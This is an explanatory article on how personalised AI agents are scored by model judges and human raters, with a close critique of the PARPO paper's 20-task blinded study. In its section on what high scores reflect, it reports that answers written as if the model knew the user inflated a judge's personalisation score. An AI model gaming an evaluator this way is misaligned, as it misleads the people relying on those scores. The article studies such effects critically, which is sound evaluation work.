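# Scoring personalised AI agents: what model judges and human raters can show about relevance to the user

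## What does it mean to score an answer for a particular user?

A personalised agent is an AI assistant that uses tools and information about its user to decide what to do and say. The tools may include a calendar, a map search or a shopping cart, and the information may range from a list of dietary habits to a record of old conversations. A large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, chooses the agent's steps and writes its answers. Developers want to know whether those answers suit the users who asked for them. Asking users is slow and expensive, so in many evaluations somebody else, or another language model, grades the answers using a description of the user.

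*From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why the description matters with two people who ask an agent to plan a one-day trip in Tokyo. One loves museums and the other is an anime fan, so a plan that delights the first may bore the second. A request paired with a particular user is a user-conditioned task, meaning that the best answer depends on who is asking.

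The two trips diverge well before the agent writes its answer. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary agent as a rule π(aₜ | sₜ, hₜ). At step t, the rule selects an action a, given the state s of the outside world (the request and the results of earlier searches) and the agent's internal state h (roughly, its working notes). A personalised agent follows π(aₜ | sₜ, hₜ, pᵤ), where pᵤ is whatever information the system has about user u's preferences. The extra term can change any step. For example, the agent might look up museum opening hours for one user and comic shops for the other. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the request through every tool call to the final answer.

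An agent's information about a user often comes in a user profile, a written description that the rater usually gets too. *Evaluating Personalized Tool-Augmented LLMs from the Perspectives of Personalization and Proactivity* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced ETAPP, a set of test tasks that uses 16 profiles. One describes James Harrington, a 45-year-old chief executive in San Francisco who follows a Mediterranean diet, listens to jazz and classical music and prefers to fly first class. Each of these details is called an attribute. ETAPP pairs every profile with each of 50 requests, which makes 800 tasks.

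### What one answer for everybody costs

Suppose the agent has only two plans to offer in Tokyo, museums (plan 1) and anime (plan 2). For each user, let z be the probability that this user prefers plan 1. An agent that gives everyone the same plan does best by picking the one with more support, and the average chance that a user gets the preferred plan is then

max(E[z], 1 − E[z]),

where E means the average over users. An agent that chooses separately for each user achieves

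E[max(z, 1 − z)].

Zhang, Li and colleagues prove in an appendix that the second quantity is never smaller than the first. (The function max(z, 1 − z) is convex, so the result follows from Jensen's inequality.)

Suppose z is 0.9 for the museum lover and 0.2 for the anime fan. The average z is 0.55, so the best single plan for both is plan 1 (museums), with an average value of 0.55. Tailoring gives the museum lover plan 1, worth 0.9, and the anime fan plan 2, worth 0.8, for an average of 0.85. The paper writes the gain from tailoring as E[|z − ½|] − |E[z] − ½|, which here is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30.

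According to the paper, the gain from separate answers is typically positive when preferences differ. In this model, however, people who hold the same preference with different strength gain nothing. If the second user had z = 0.6, for example, both users would lean towards museums, and the single plan and the tailored plans would both score 0.75.

The formula also assumes the agent knows each user's true z, but a real agent has to guess it. If the agent mixes up the two users completely, the value of tailoring drops to 0.15, compared with 0.55 for offering everybody a museum tour. With these numbers, the agent must recognise which user it is serving about 57% of the time to break even. So "never worse" holds for an agent that knows its users, and the scoring is supposed to test whether a given agent does.

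### Why there is no answer key

For a sum or a factual question, a program can compare the agent's answer with the correct one. This exact-match approach works only when a question has one correct answer, but the Tokyo request has at least two.

BLEU and ROUGE are older, less strict measures that have long been standard in machine translation and summarisation. They count the words and phrases that a generated text shares with a reference text, usually written by a person. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models*, raise two problems with using them to score personalised text: users can't all be expected to write a reference, and even with one, overlap cannot separate how personal a text is from how well written or on-topic it is. For example, two Tokyo itineraries may share nearly all their wording about trains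 and lunch breaks but differ in five place names, which are what the users care about.

Reference answers for assistants are scarce for reasons besides cost. *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) points out that people who consult an assistant read answers and do not write them, so there is generally no user-written text to compare against. Some preferences can still be checked mechanically, such as whether a restaurant list for a vegan includes a steakhouse. There is no such definite check for a taste for brisk, informal prose, or for most of what makes a day out enjoyable.

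### How a model judge produces a score

The remaining option is judgement. Human judgement is costly, so evaluators often use a model judge, which is a language model they prompt to score or compare answers. This practice is also called "LLM-as-a-judge".

The ETAPP judge prompt contains the request, the user profile, and the agent's whole solution, including its tool calls and the tools' replies. It also describes each level of a 0-to-5 scale. For personalisation, a 5 requires a perfect match with the user's preferences and context, and a 2 is for a generic response that ignores major preferences. Finally, the prompt lists key points, specific requirements that people wrote in advance for that request. The judge must comment on each key point, score it from 0 to 2, and then give a final score.

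In one published example, the agent played "So What" by Miles Davis at 40% volume for a relaxing morning. For personalisation, the judge gave full marks on all three points (the user's favourite genres, listening habits and usual volume) and a final score of 5. It gave the same run only 2 for proactivity, meaning useful help beyond the request, because the agent hadn't suggested any other music.

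Without key points to check an answer against, the judge gives it a single overall rating, called a holistic score. Hao and colleagues compared their judge's scores with human scores on 96 rollouts and found that the judge tended to mark too generously when it had no key points. For proactivity, 89.6% of the judge's scores fell within one point of the human score when it had key points, compared with about half when it did not. However, whoever writes the key points decides in advance what matters to the user.

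Single scoring gives each answer its own mark, while pairwise scoring compares two answers and picks the better one. Wang and colleagues chose pairwise scoring on the grounds that even people find it much easier to say which of two texts is more personalised than to say how personalised one text is. In a pairwise judge prompt from *P-GenRM* (2026), for instance, the judge receives basic demographic information about the user and must give a short rationale and a 1 or a 2 for the better response.

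Because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first, evaluators have to vary the order. Wang and colleagues repeat each comparison an even number of times and swap the answers in half of them. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) describes a simpler method for comparing personalised answers with generic ones, which a system produces without any information about the user. It randomises the order and tests whether the personalised answers win significantly more or less than 50% of the time. Pairwise scoring shows which answer is better but not whether either is good, so a poor Tokyo plan can still win against a worse one.

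People and models agree more easily on narrow questions about an answer than on overall ones. In one case in *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven humans and 21 model judges compared the same two responses. All seven humans found response A warmer and response B more direct, and no model judge disagreed, though a few expressed no view. When asked which response they preferred overall, the models chose A by 15 to 6 and the humans chose B by 4 to 3. This is one case with a thin human majority, and response A was cut short in the source data. Still, it separates describing an answer from deciding how much each of its qualities should count, two steps that a single overall score combines.

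### Four things a high score might reflect

Suppose the museum lover's plan gets 5 out of 5 for how well it suits her. It may simply be a good plan, with sensible timings and clear directions that any visitor would appreciate. It may mention her attributes, opening with "since you love museums" before giving the standard tourist route. It may fit her written profile because its stops are museums. Or it may suit the woman herself, who has perhaps seen the National Museum twice and would rather look at ceramics. Only the last of these is personal relevance. The score, called user relevance in the study discussed in later sections, is an attempt to measure it.

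Spohn and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the first two possibilities from the others. They generated answers to 100 prompts without giving the answering model any user data, so no answer could have been personalised. They used a larger and a much smaller version of the same model, Qwen3.5. They also ran the larger one with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well, and with an instruction to be warm. A model judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored all the answers on what the paper gives as a 1–10 scale.

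| Answers from | Overall quality | Personalisation, judge sees no profile | Personalisation, judge sees a randomly drawn profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 |
| Small model | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 |
| Large model, told to write as if it knew the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 |
| Large model, told to be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 |

The large model scored higher than the small one on personalisation in both columns, which can only be because its answers were better for any user, or at least more to the judge's taste. Pretending to know the user raised the personalisation score further, even though the judge rated overall quality lower. When the judge was given a profile, pretending raised the score much less, and a warm tone without any pretence raised it about as much.

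Mentioning a user's attribute can make an answer worse. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes an assistant with a stored note that its user enjoys a lively home full of guests. The user then asks for help with a moody cat. With the note in its input, the model became far more likely to produce words such as "reunion" and "lively", which have nothing to do with the cat. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, therefore count a personalised answer as successful only if it improves on a generic one.

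Profiles leave things out and can be wrong, and the gap between a profile and the person is harder to see from outside. Zhang, Liu and August found that a language model extracting attributes from real conversations had concluded that someone "is learning French" from a single translation request. An answer full of French vocabulary tips would fit that profile but might not be relevant to the person.

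A shopping example from Zhang, Li and colleagues shows how the four can mix in one answer. Jordan Carter, a 28-year-old blogger in Los Angeles who likes attractive, vegan-friendly products, asks for cheaper alternatives to the items in her cart. The agent trained with PARPO, the method the paper proposes, totals the cart at $374.95 and finds savings of up to $117.12, which would please any shopper. It recommends a cheaper smart speaker and adds that it would look right in Jordan's home office, which mentions her attributes and arguably fits them. It also suggests replacing organic cotton bed sheets with cotton or microfibre ones. Only Jordan could say whether that suits her, because it depends on why she picked organic.

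### Who does the rating

The target user, the person an answer is for, knows things that her profile doesn't include, such as what she did on her last trip, how tired she is, and whether a stated preference still holds. She may be a poor judge of other matters, such as whether a museum opens on Mondays, but nobody else has the same evidence about what is relevant to her. Zhang, Liu and August conclude that, ideally, the user should be the one to judge a personalised answer.

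A third-party rater is a human who scores an answer meant for someone else. This rater can check facts, spot a clumsy reference to the user's hobbies and imagine how it would feel to receive the answer. But the rater knows the user only through the profile, and fills any gaps with personal taste or guesses about similar people. For this reason, Wang and colleagues doubt that third-party raters can serve as a gold standard.

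A model judge works from the text in its prompt and general patterns learned in training, and it can be very good with the text. Wang and colleagues asked a model judge and trained annotators to tell a passage that a user had written from one that an older model had generated for the same user. The model was right 90% of the time and the annotators around 70%. This tested recognition of someone's writing, though, and the answer could be found in the samples. The museum lover's profile, by contrast, doesn't show that they are tired of the National Museum, so a model judge has no way to know it.

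In the 20-task study that includes Jordan's case, the raters were 15 human experts and four model judges. No target user could have taken part, because the users, including Jordan Carter, are fictional. A language model wrote the ETAPP profiles, and people checked them for variety and consistency.

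## How does a blinded rollout study work, and what did one find?

In a blinded rollout study, several agents attempt the same tasks, and raters score the answers without knowing which agent wrote which. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran a small one for their May 2026 paper, comparing PARPO, the system they had built, with three others. The paper describes the study in two paragraphs and a figure, after a much larger set of automatic tests. People and model judges scored the same answers, and both rated relevance to the user.

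### The tasks

The 20 tasks come from ETAPP, which Hao and colleagues built for assistants that use tools. An agent in ETAPP can call 33 functions in nine categories, for example to read a calendar, search for flights, play music, view a shopping cart or run a bath. Two further functions let the agent search for tools in tests where it starts without a list of them.

The functions run in a sandbox, a closed software environment that returns stored data. Most of the data is real, including weather records and Amazon product listings, but GPT-4o wrote the news items. Two agents that send the same product search get the same results, so a website outage can't put either at a disadvantage.

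Each of the 16 user profiles also has detailed preferences for every category of tool except weather. James Harrington, the chief executive with the Mediterranean diet, works out four times a week and bookmarks *TechCrunch* and the *Harvard Business Review*. He also has a nine-day history of appointments, emails, workouts and hourly health readings. A language model wrote the detailed preferences, and people checked both the preferences and the history.

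People wrote the 50 requests by hand and made sure the stored histories contained enough information to answer them. Each request comes with a time and a place. The same plain request for something to eat calls for different work depending on the user. For Harrington, a good agent might look up his recent workouts before suggesting a Mediterranean dish.

Xu and colleagues list other tests of personal tool use, such as PTBench and FamilyTool, that measure accuracy. ETAPP uses a model judge because many sequences of tool calls can serve a user well. The judge scores personalisation, proactivity and procedure (whether the answer is complete and correct). The 20-task study used ETAPP's tasks but measured question relevance, user relevance and readability instead.

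### The four systems

Two of the systems, PARPO and SkillRL, had been trained for this kind of task. The other two, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

PARPO is a form of reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task several times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the better attempts more likely in future. A common method called GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group. PARPO's developers argue that this misleads the agent when training pools different users, because a score that is excellent for one user may be ordinary for another. PARPO therefore scores general quality and personal fit separately, and it compares personal fit with the user's own record. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the credit for personal fit is

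A = (R − b) / √v, where b = max(group average, m − γ√v).

Here R is the attempt's personal score, m is a running average of this user's past personal scores, v is the variance of those scores, and γ sets how far below that average the bar b may drop.

Suppose four attempts at one request score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so the group average is 0.65. If the user's running average is 0.8, √v is 0.1 and γ is 1, the bar is 0.7. The attempt that scored 0.8 gets a credit of +1, but the one that scored 0.7 gets none, even though it beat the group average. In a weak group, beating the average is not enough to get credit. PARPO adds this credit to a similar figure for general quality.

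The full system also has a memory of skills from earlier tasks, and it searches this memory for skills that suit the user. On ETAPP, removing the memory cut the overall score from 0.771 to 0.701, while replacing PARPO, the training method the system is named after, with GRPO cut it to 0.723. A win for the full system therefore can't be credited to PARPO alone.

SkillRL turns successful rollouts into reusable skills and feeds them back into training. In the benchmark tests, PARPO's developers gave competing methods ETAPP's personalisation reward to make the comparison fair. This makes SkillRL the closest comparison, so a lead over it is more informative than a lead over the two outside models.

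The two outside models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 and were old by the time of the study. One of the judges, GPT-5.4, is a much later OpenAI model. By November 2026, *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, was citing GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The PARPO paper's benchmark tables include a newer Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4, which came close to SkillRL on personalisation. The developers don't explain why the 20-task study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. Beating these two older models shows little about how PARPO would compare with the assistants people use now.

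### The scoring and the result

Each system independently answered all 20 tasks, producing 80 answers. The researchers anonymised the answers and gave them to the 15 experts and the four model judges (Gemini-3.1-Pro, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1). If every rater scored every answer on all three measures, the experts gave 3,600 scores and the model judges gave 960.

PARPO came first on average with the experts and with each of the four model judges. Its largest lead was on user relevance. The developers report that the lead held across individual experts, so it did not come from a few enthusiasts. They present the results in charts and give no averages in the text.

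The charts split only the experts' scores by measure. For the model judges, they show overall scores, which combine user relevance, question relevance and readability. Four model judges preferred PARPO's answers overall, but the study doesn't show how any of them scored user relevance. A judge could have put PARPO first mainly because its answers dealt with the request more fully.

The developers interpret the lead on user relevance as a sign of "stronger personalization rather than merely better fluency". The experts' scores give some support to ruling out fluency alone, because if PARPO merely wrote more smoothly, its biggest lead would probably be on readability. But better tool use could also explain the lead on relevance. An agent that gets its tools to work can offer the user real products at real prices, and a rater may well call that relevant whether or not the agent has understood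 the user's tastes.

In their conclusion, the developers name the small scale of the human evaluation as a key limitation. They attribute it to the cost of annotation and the shortage of available experts, and call for more tasks and a larger, more diverse group of raters.

### What the paper leaves out

The appendices contain proofs, training settings and the prompts for the automatic benchmarks. Neither they nor the description of the study supply several things that a reader would need to interpret the experts' scores:

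- The instructions to raters are missing, including any definition of user relevance. It's also unclear whether raters read the full user profile or a short summary, and whether they saw the tool calls or only the final answers.
- The paper calls the raters experts without giving their field, how the researchers recruited them, or whether they had any connection to the project.
- There is no agreement coefficient, a number for how closely raters' scores match. One chart shows each expert's average for each system, but two experts can have the same averages and still disagree about most individual answers.
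- The study comes with no confidence intervals or significance test, although the main benchmark table has one.
- There are no results per task. PARPO may have won narrowly on most of the 20 or by a wide margin on a few where its rivals' tools failed.
- PARPO and SkillRL each come in a version with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, and the paper doesn't specify which versions took part.

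The selection of tasks is unclear too. The description of the study refers to 20 tasks "with rich user-specific contexts", while the conclusion calls them "randomly sampled". Both can be true if the researchers drew the 20 at random from tasks with rich contexts, or if they regard all of ETAPP as rich. If they drew only from the richest tasks, the sample would favour agents trained to use such context, and the result would apply only to tasks of that kind. A draw from all 800 tasks would probably include some where taste hardly matters.

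The paper also does not establish whether PARPO and SkillRL had already been trained on the 20 tasks. The study's own training programme did not train GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet on them. Hao and colleagues showed why prior training matters when they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 200 worked examples from ETAPP and tested it on new users. Its personalisation score rose from 2.65 to 3.49 on requests that had appeared in training, and from 2.64 to 3.14 on new requests. The gain was roughly a third of a point larger on familiar requests, on a five-point scale.

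The appendix describes how PARPO's developers separated training from testing for ETAPP-Hard, a harder variant of ETAPP that they made themselves. A language model wrote 200 new requests, and the developers paired each with all 16 users, shuffled the resulting 3,200 tasks, and set aside 320 for testing. Because they shuffled after pairing, almost every request in the test set also appears in the training set with other users, and all 16 users appear there too. Success on this test set therefore shows that an agent can handle new combinations of familiar requests and users.

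The appendices give no such split for the original ETAPP, the source of the 20 tasks. Even a clean split might not have fully separated the two, because the model that wrote the harder requests was given original ETAPP requests as inspiration. Part of PARPO's lead over the two outside models may therefore come from familiarity with the 16 users and the kinds of thing they ask for, though this does not mean that it had memorised the answers.

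### Four answers about a shopping cart

The paper's one worked example is the request from Jordan Carter, the fictional blogger who wants cheaper alternatives to the items in her cart. The appendix prints a condensed version of each system's answer, without the scores.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet never opened the cart. It told Jordan it had not seen the contents and asked what the product was, how much she wanted to spend and which brands she liked. ETAPP has a function for viewing the cart, so either the model did not call it or the researchers' set-up did not offer it. A rater would be right to mark this answer down, because it gives Jordan nothing to act on. But the low mark would look like poor personalisation when the cause was a single missing tool call, and it would not show how well the model could have matched products to her taste.

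SkillRL did get the contents of the cart, but its product search returned no valid results, and its reply included this fact. It instead suggested products that fitted Jordan's profile: a cheaper smart speaker, vegan sneakers from Reformation or Pact, and a backpack from Columbia or Patagonia. GPT-4o suggested a cheaper option for each of five items (a speaker, bed sheets, a book, vegan sneakers and a travel backpack) and ended with an offer of more specific alternatives.

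The opening line of PARPO's answer describes it as a "personalized cost-effective alternatives guide". The researchers had removed the system's name, but readers learn from this line that the answer is supposed to be personal before they see whether it is. The answer also links its recommendations to Jordan's home décor, travels and work as a blogger. Its more concrete strengths are chiefly the exact prices and a total for the cart.

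PARPO's printed answer deals with a speaker at $129.99, bed sheets at $59.99 and a book at $14.99, which total $204.97. The whole cart comes to $374.95, and the remaining $169.98 is presumably for the sneakers and backpack that SkillRL and GPT-4o discuss. The promised saving of up to $117.12 is almost exactly the $80 from the speaker plus the $37 from the sheets, so PARPO seems to have found nothing cheaper for the vegan sneakers or the travel backpack. These two items have the most obvious connection to Jordan's profile, which mentions a vegan-friendly lifestyle and travel gear.

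GPT-4o covered both and named two vegan shoe sellers for the sneakers, but its suggestions were vaguer, mostly price ranges and brand names. A rater could reasonably prefer GPT-4o's answer for its completeness or PARPO's for connecting the products to the user. Without seeing the cart, a rater could spot the gap in PARPO's answer only by comparing it with the others.

### The paper's other tables

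The automatic benchmarks also test how PARPO handles personalisation, and the table below shows the relevant scores. Where there are two numbers, they are for the smaller and larger versions of the system.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | SkillRL | PARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETAPP, Personal (0–5) | 2.59 | 3.97 | 4.03 / 4.09 | 4.23 / 4.23 |
| ETAPP-Hard, Personal (0–5) | 2.16 | 3.61 | 3.87 / 4.12 | 4.05 / 4.32 |
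| SJAgent, Profile Match (0–4) | 3.89 | 3.79 | 2.85 / 3.02 | 2.90 / 3.14 |

On ETAPP, the model judge ranks PARPO first for personalisation, as the experts did for user relevance. PARPO leads GPT-4o by about 1.6 points but SkillRL by 0.2 or less. Most of the improvement seems to come from training on ETAPP rather than from PARPO's particular method. The larger version of PARPO starts from Qwen3-8B, which scored 2.15 on personalisation without this training. Ordinary GRPO raised that to 3.95, and the full PARPO system raised it to 4.23. GRPO alone therefore accounts for 1.80 of the 2.08 points gained, and two systems trained on ETAPP would probably have beaten GPT-4o whichever method they used.

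GPT-4o's score also depends heavily on how researchers run it. Hao and colleagues gave a November 2024 version 3.43 for personalisation when it had to find its own tools and wrote out its reasoning before each call, and 2.19 when it called tools directly. Their judging set-up differed from the PARPO paper's, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 2.59 in the table. But the 1.24-point gap between the two ways of running the model is several times PARPO's lead over SkillRL. The description of the 20-task study doesn't specify how GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet called their tools.

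The ranking is different on SJAgent, a benchmark in which merchants on 1688, a large Chinese wholesale platform, ask for help with decisions such as which products to sell. The agent gathers market data and writes a report, and a model judge scores the report from 0 to 4 on five measures. The measure closest to user relevance is Profile Match, which is how well the report suits the merchant. PARPO beat the other trained systems on it, but GPT-4o scored 3.89 against PARPO's 2.90 and 3.14. The developers omit Profile Match from their list of measures on which PARPO leads.

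PARPO still has the higher total on SJAgent, at 0.81 and 0.83 out of 1 against GPT-4o's 0.73. Its whole lead comes from Data Authenticity, a measure of whether the report's claims rest on traceable evidence. PARPO scored about 3.4 on that measure and GPT-4o only 1.0. GPT-4o is slightly ahead on the other four measures combined, with 13.5 points out of 16 against PARPO's 12.8 and 13.1. The judge apparently rated GPT-4o's reports as well suited to the merchants but poorly supported by evidence. A merchant might therefore prefer PARPO's report, but for its reliable information rather than for a closer personal fit.

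On SJAgent, the developers trained only the planner, which chooses which analyses to run. A separate, fixed model wrote the reports, so training with PARPO could do little to improve how they addressed a particular merchant. This may explain part of the gap on Profile Match. It also means that the evidence for PARPO's advantage in personalisation comes from ETAPP and its harder variant, which use the same 16 fictional users.

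## What are raters asked to score, and are the scores separate?

Raters in the 20-task study scored each answer for question relevance, user relevance and readability, and PARPO's biggest lead was on user relevance. Zhang, Li and colleagues take this as a sign of better personalisation, which makes sense only if the user relevance score reflects something the other two scores don't. Their names suggest that question relevance is how well an answer addresses the request as worded, user relevance is how well it suits the described user, and readability is how easy it is to read and follow.

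Suppose a vegan asks for three places to have dinner within walking distance of her hotel.

| Answer | Question relevance | User relevance | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tidy list of three steakhouses around the corner | High | Low | High |
| A clear recipe for a vegan curry | Low | High | High |
| Three nearby vegan restaurants, somewhere in a 700-word paragraph about tram routes and opening hours | High | High | Low |

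So any combination of high and low is possible across the three scores, but only if raters read each criterion narrowly. A rater may feel that steakhouses don't answer a vegan's question at all, or that a recipe is useless to someone in a hotel room. Both reactions are sensible, and both make question relevance and user relevance rise and fall together. An instruction such as "ignore the profile when you score question relevance" would settle the steakhouse case.

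### Other ways to divide up an answer

In AuPEL, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023, a model judge compares two texts on quality, relevance and personalisation, using different information for each. For quality, it gets only the two texts. For relevance, it also gets the topic, such as the title of a book review. For personalisation, it gets samples of the user's past writing instead of the topic, and picks the text more likely to come from the same author. In the researchers' example, a book review that mentions how much the reviewer's two-year-old likes a toy is personalised but not relevant. Treating personalisation as authorship makes sense for a tool that drafts reviews in a user's name, but less sense for a dinner recommendation, which doesn't need to sound like the person who asked for it.

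ETAPP's judge scores procedure, personalisation and proactivity from 0 to 5. Procedure covers the tool calls as well as the final answer. ETAPP has no separate readability score, though concise content is a criterion for the top procedure score.

Zhang, Li and colleagues add up the three ETAPP scores and divide by 15 to get a total between 0 and 1. This total doesn't show how much each score contributes to a lead. The larger version of PARPO beat the larger SkillRL by 0.054, but personalisation accounted for only about 17% of that lead, with the rest split nearly equally between procedure and proactivity. Between the smaller versions, the lead was 0.030, and personalisation accounted for about 46% of it, more than either of the other scores.

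*MIRROR* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of training models to write for particular users, measured quality and fit with separate tools. A model judge rated quality on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. To measure fit, it broke the generated text and the user's own text into small points of content and style and checked how well they matched. The researchers argue that training a model to copy a user's style can make its writing less professional, which a single score for personalisation could easily fail to show.

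### Wording decides what earns a point

MAPLE is an assistant that stores what it learns about a user and retrieves it for later requests. Piskala (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested it on 150 invented people with five traits each, such as being vegetarian or having young children. Eight turns of conversation revealed the traits, and two requests on new topics then tested whether the assistant used them. A model judge read the traits, the request and the answer, and gave a score from 1 to 5. The levels differ from those in the ETAPP judge prompt by Hao and colleagues:

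| Score | ETAPP, personalisation | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Perfect match with preferences and context | Several relevant traits woven in naturally |
| 4 | Covers key preferences, with minor gaps | Appropriate references to traits |
| 3 | Basic personalisation, misses critical details | Generic but helpful |
| 2 | Generic, ignores major preferences | Misses chances to personalise |
| 1 | Ignores the user, no practical value | Contradicts known preferences |
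| 0 | No personalisation, irrelevant or harmful | (no such level) |

A helpful answer that would suit anybody therefore gets 3 on MAPLE's scale and at most 2 on ETAPP's. ETAPP's level 1 also mixes fit with usefulness, since it describes an answer that ignores the user and has no practical value.

The top level of MAPLE's scale requires an answer to use more than one trait, which is a problem when some traits are better left out. One of Piskala's invented users lives alone in a cold climate and has a bad back. When this user asked for ideas for redecorating a living room, MAPLE recommended ergonomic seating, warm colours and "comfortable single-person arrangements". The user might like the first two ideas but also want seating for friends. A more tactful answer would not bring up living alone, but the scale gives no extra credit for leaving out a trait. If only one trait matters to a request,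 an answer that uses just that one gets at most a 4 on a strict reading. If none matters, the ideal answer gets a 3.

Piskala also reports a trait incorporation rate, the share of relevant traits that an answer uses. This is fairer when only one trait is relevant, because an answer that uses it can now score 100%. The rate still doesn't reward tact, because if a judge thinks living alone is relevant to furniture, an answer that tactfully leaves it out scores lower. ETAPP's proactivity score has a similar problem. An answer that does what the user asked and nothing more gets 1 out of 5, even if the user's profile includes a preference for short answers.

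The format of a scale also affects the scores. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten reasoning models as judges. When the models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, changing the rating scale alone shifted their measured bias by up to 0.93 points. When they marked answers to questions as right or wrong, detailed prompts cut their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, although design choices rarely affected their accuracy. A bare label such as "user relevance" leaves a judge more freedom than either task.

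Judges may not follow the scale's wording anyway. Piskala compared MAPLE with a version of the assistant that was given only the current request and no information about the user. On a literal reading of the scale, a helpful answer from such an assistant should get a 3. Its answers averaged 4.17, and 15% got a 5. Some of these may be lucky matches, or the request itself may have hinted at a trait. But an average above 4 would take a lot of luck, so the judge was probably also giving credit for general helpfulness. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of model judges, cites earlier research which found that models frequently apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt.

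### The halo effect

A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression influences their scores for separate qualities. A rater who likes the tidy steakhouse list might give it 3 for user relevance when it deserves 1. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work on halo effects in human ratings from as early as 1920, and on related effects in model judges. The review of model judges reports that they often conflate fluency with relevance, and treats this as a problem of discriminant validity (whether scores for different qualities measure different things).

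Correlating the scores can help show whether they are separate. If readable answers nearly always get high marks for user relevance, raters may be basing both scores on one overall impression. But even perfect raters would produce some correlation, because good agents tend to be good at several things.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tries to remove this legitimate part first. Twelve model judges scored 977 practice essays for a Brazilian national exam on five competencies. A statistical model then predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. For a personalised answer, such a model might predict 4.2 for readability and 3.9 for user relevance. If a rater gives 5 for both, the residuals are +0.8 and +1.1. If the residuals rise and fall together across many answers,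 an impression of each answer is probably carrying over from one score to the other.

Sunkavalli found that models seemed less prone to halo than trained humans when both scored the same English essays. On one set of essays, the median correlation between residuals was 0.19 for the models, and the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the other set, the models' median was 0.37, and the humans had 0.53 and 0.59. The models had seemed at least as prone to halo in an earlier comparison, where they and the humans scored different essays. In that comparison, the models' correlations averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, while the humans' ranged from 0.00 to 0.26.

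The human figures had risen because the statistical model now included the model judges' scores. A halo figure therefore depends heavily on how the researcher calculates it, and Sunkavalli considers the comparison between models and humans unresolved.

Asking for each score in a separate call is a fairly cheap way to make the scores less correlated. When Sunkavalli tried this with six of the less expensive models, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it dropped for five of the six. Zhang, Li and colleagues don't report whether their raters scored the three measures together or separately.

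Scores may also influence one another in ETAPP, whose judge gives all three in one reply. Key points made the judge's personalisation and proactivity scores agree better with human scores, but its procedure scores agreed less well on average. Hao and colleagues suggest that the other two scores were lowering the procedure scores. The three scores can still differ, however. In their jazz example, the run that got 5 for personalisation and 2 for proactivity got 3 for procedure, partly because of an unnecessary tool call.

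### Changing one quality at a time

Correlated scores can suggest a halo effect, but changing one input while keeping the others the same gives better evidence of what affects a score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AuPEL's three scores correlate, and they ran two such tests. In one, they gave the text generator another user's past writing, and in the other, they gave it the wrong topic. The judge then compared the resulting texts with the originals. The table shows how often the judge preferred the original.

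| What the researchers swapped | Personalisation | Quality | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's past writing | 68.3% | 53.6% | 56.2% |
| The topic | 68.2% | 51.8% | 96.4% |

The first row is encouraging because swapping the past writing mainly affected personalisation, while the other two figures stayed fairly close to 50%. In the second row, relevance fell sharply, as it should, but personalisation fell too. The researchers attribute this to the "topic" being a title or opening line written by the user, which carried some of the user's style. If so, the judge correctly detected a drop in personalisation, and the experiment changed two qualities instead of the one intended.

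Researchers could run a cleaner version with the dinner answers. They could keep the same three vegan restaurants and scramble the layout, which should lower readability but not user relevance. They could also keep the answer unchanged and give the rater a steak lover's profile, which should lower only user relevance.

High agreement with human labels can't replace tests like these. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that scorers blind to the quality under test reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. It also proves that reliability sets no limit on validity in either direction, so a judge can give the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing.

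### Does the largest gain show better personalisation?

To test the developers' inference about PARPO, let general quality mean everything that would improve an answer for any user, such as working tools, correct prices and a sensible order. The gain on each measure is then roughly

gain = a × (improvement in general quality) + b × (improvement in fit),

where a and b differ between measures.

Suppose that one unit of general quality adds 0.9 to the score for user relevance, 0.6 to question relevance and 0.4 to readability. If an agent's general quality improves by half a unit, with no change in how well its answers fit the user, those scores rise by 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20 respectively. User relevance rises the most even though the agent has learned nothing about its users.

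These numbers are invented, but PARPO's own benchmark results suggest that the pattern is realistic. The developers retrained the smaller version without parts of its reward and scored it on ETAPP:

| Part removed from training | Change in personalisation | Change in proactivity | Change in procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for general quality | −0.47 | −0.13 | −0.17 |
| Reward for personal preference | −0.48 | −0.16 | −0.11 |

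Removing the general reward lowered the personalisation score almost as much as removing the personal one. Personalisation fell by far the most in both cases, so the size of the drop can't be used to tell which reward was missing. This could be a halo effect in the judge, or personalisation could really depend on general ability, since an agent that can't find suitable products can't tailor its choice of them. The developers give no margin of error, and their measures differ from those in the 20-task study. Still, the results show that a change in general training can greatly change a personalisation score.

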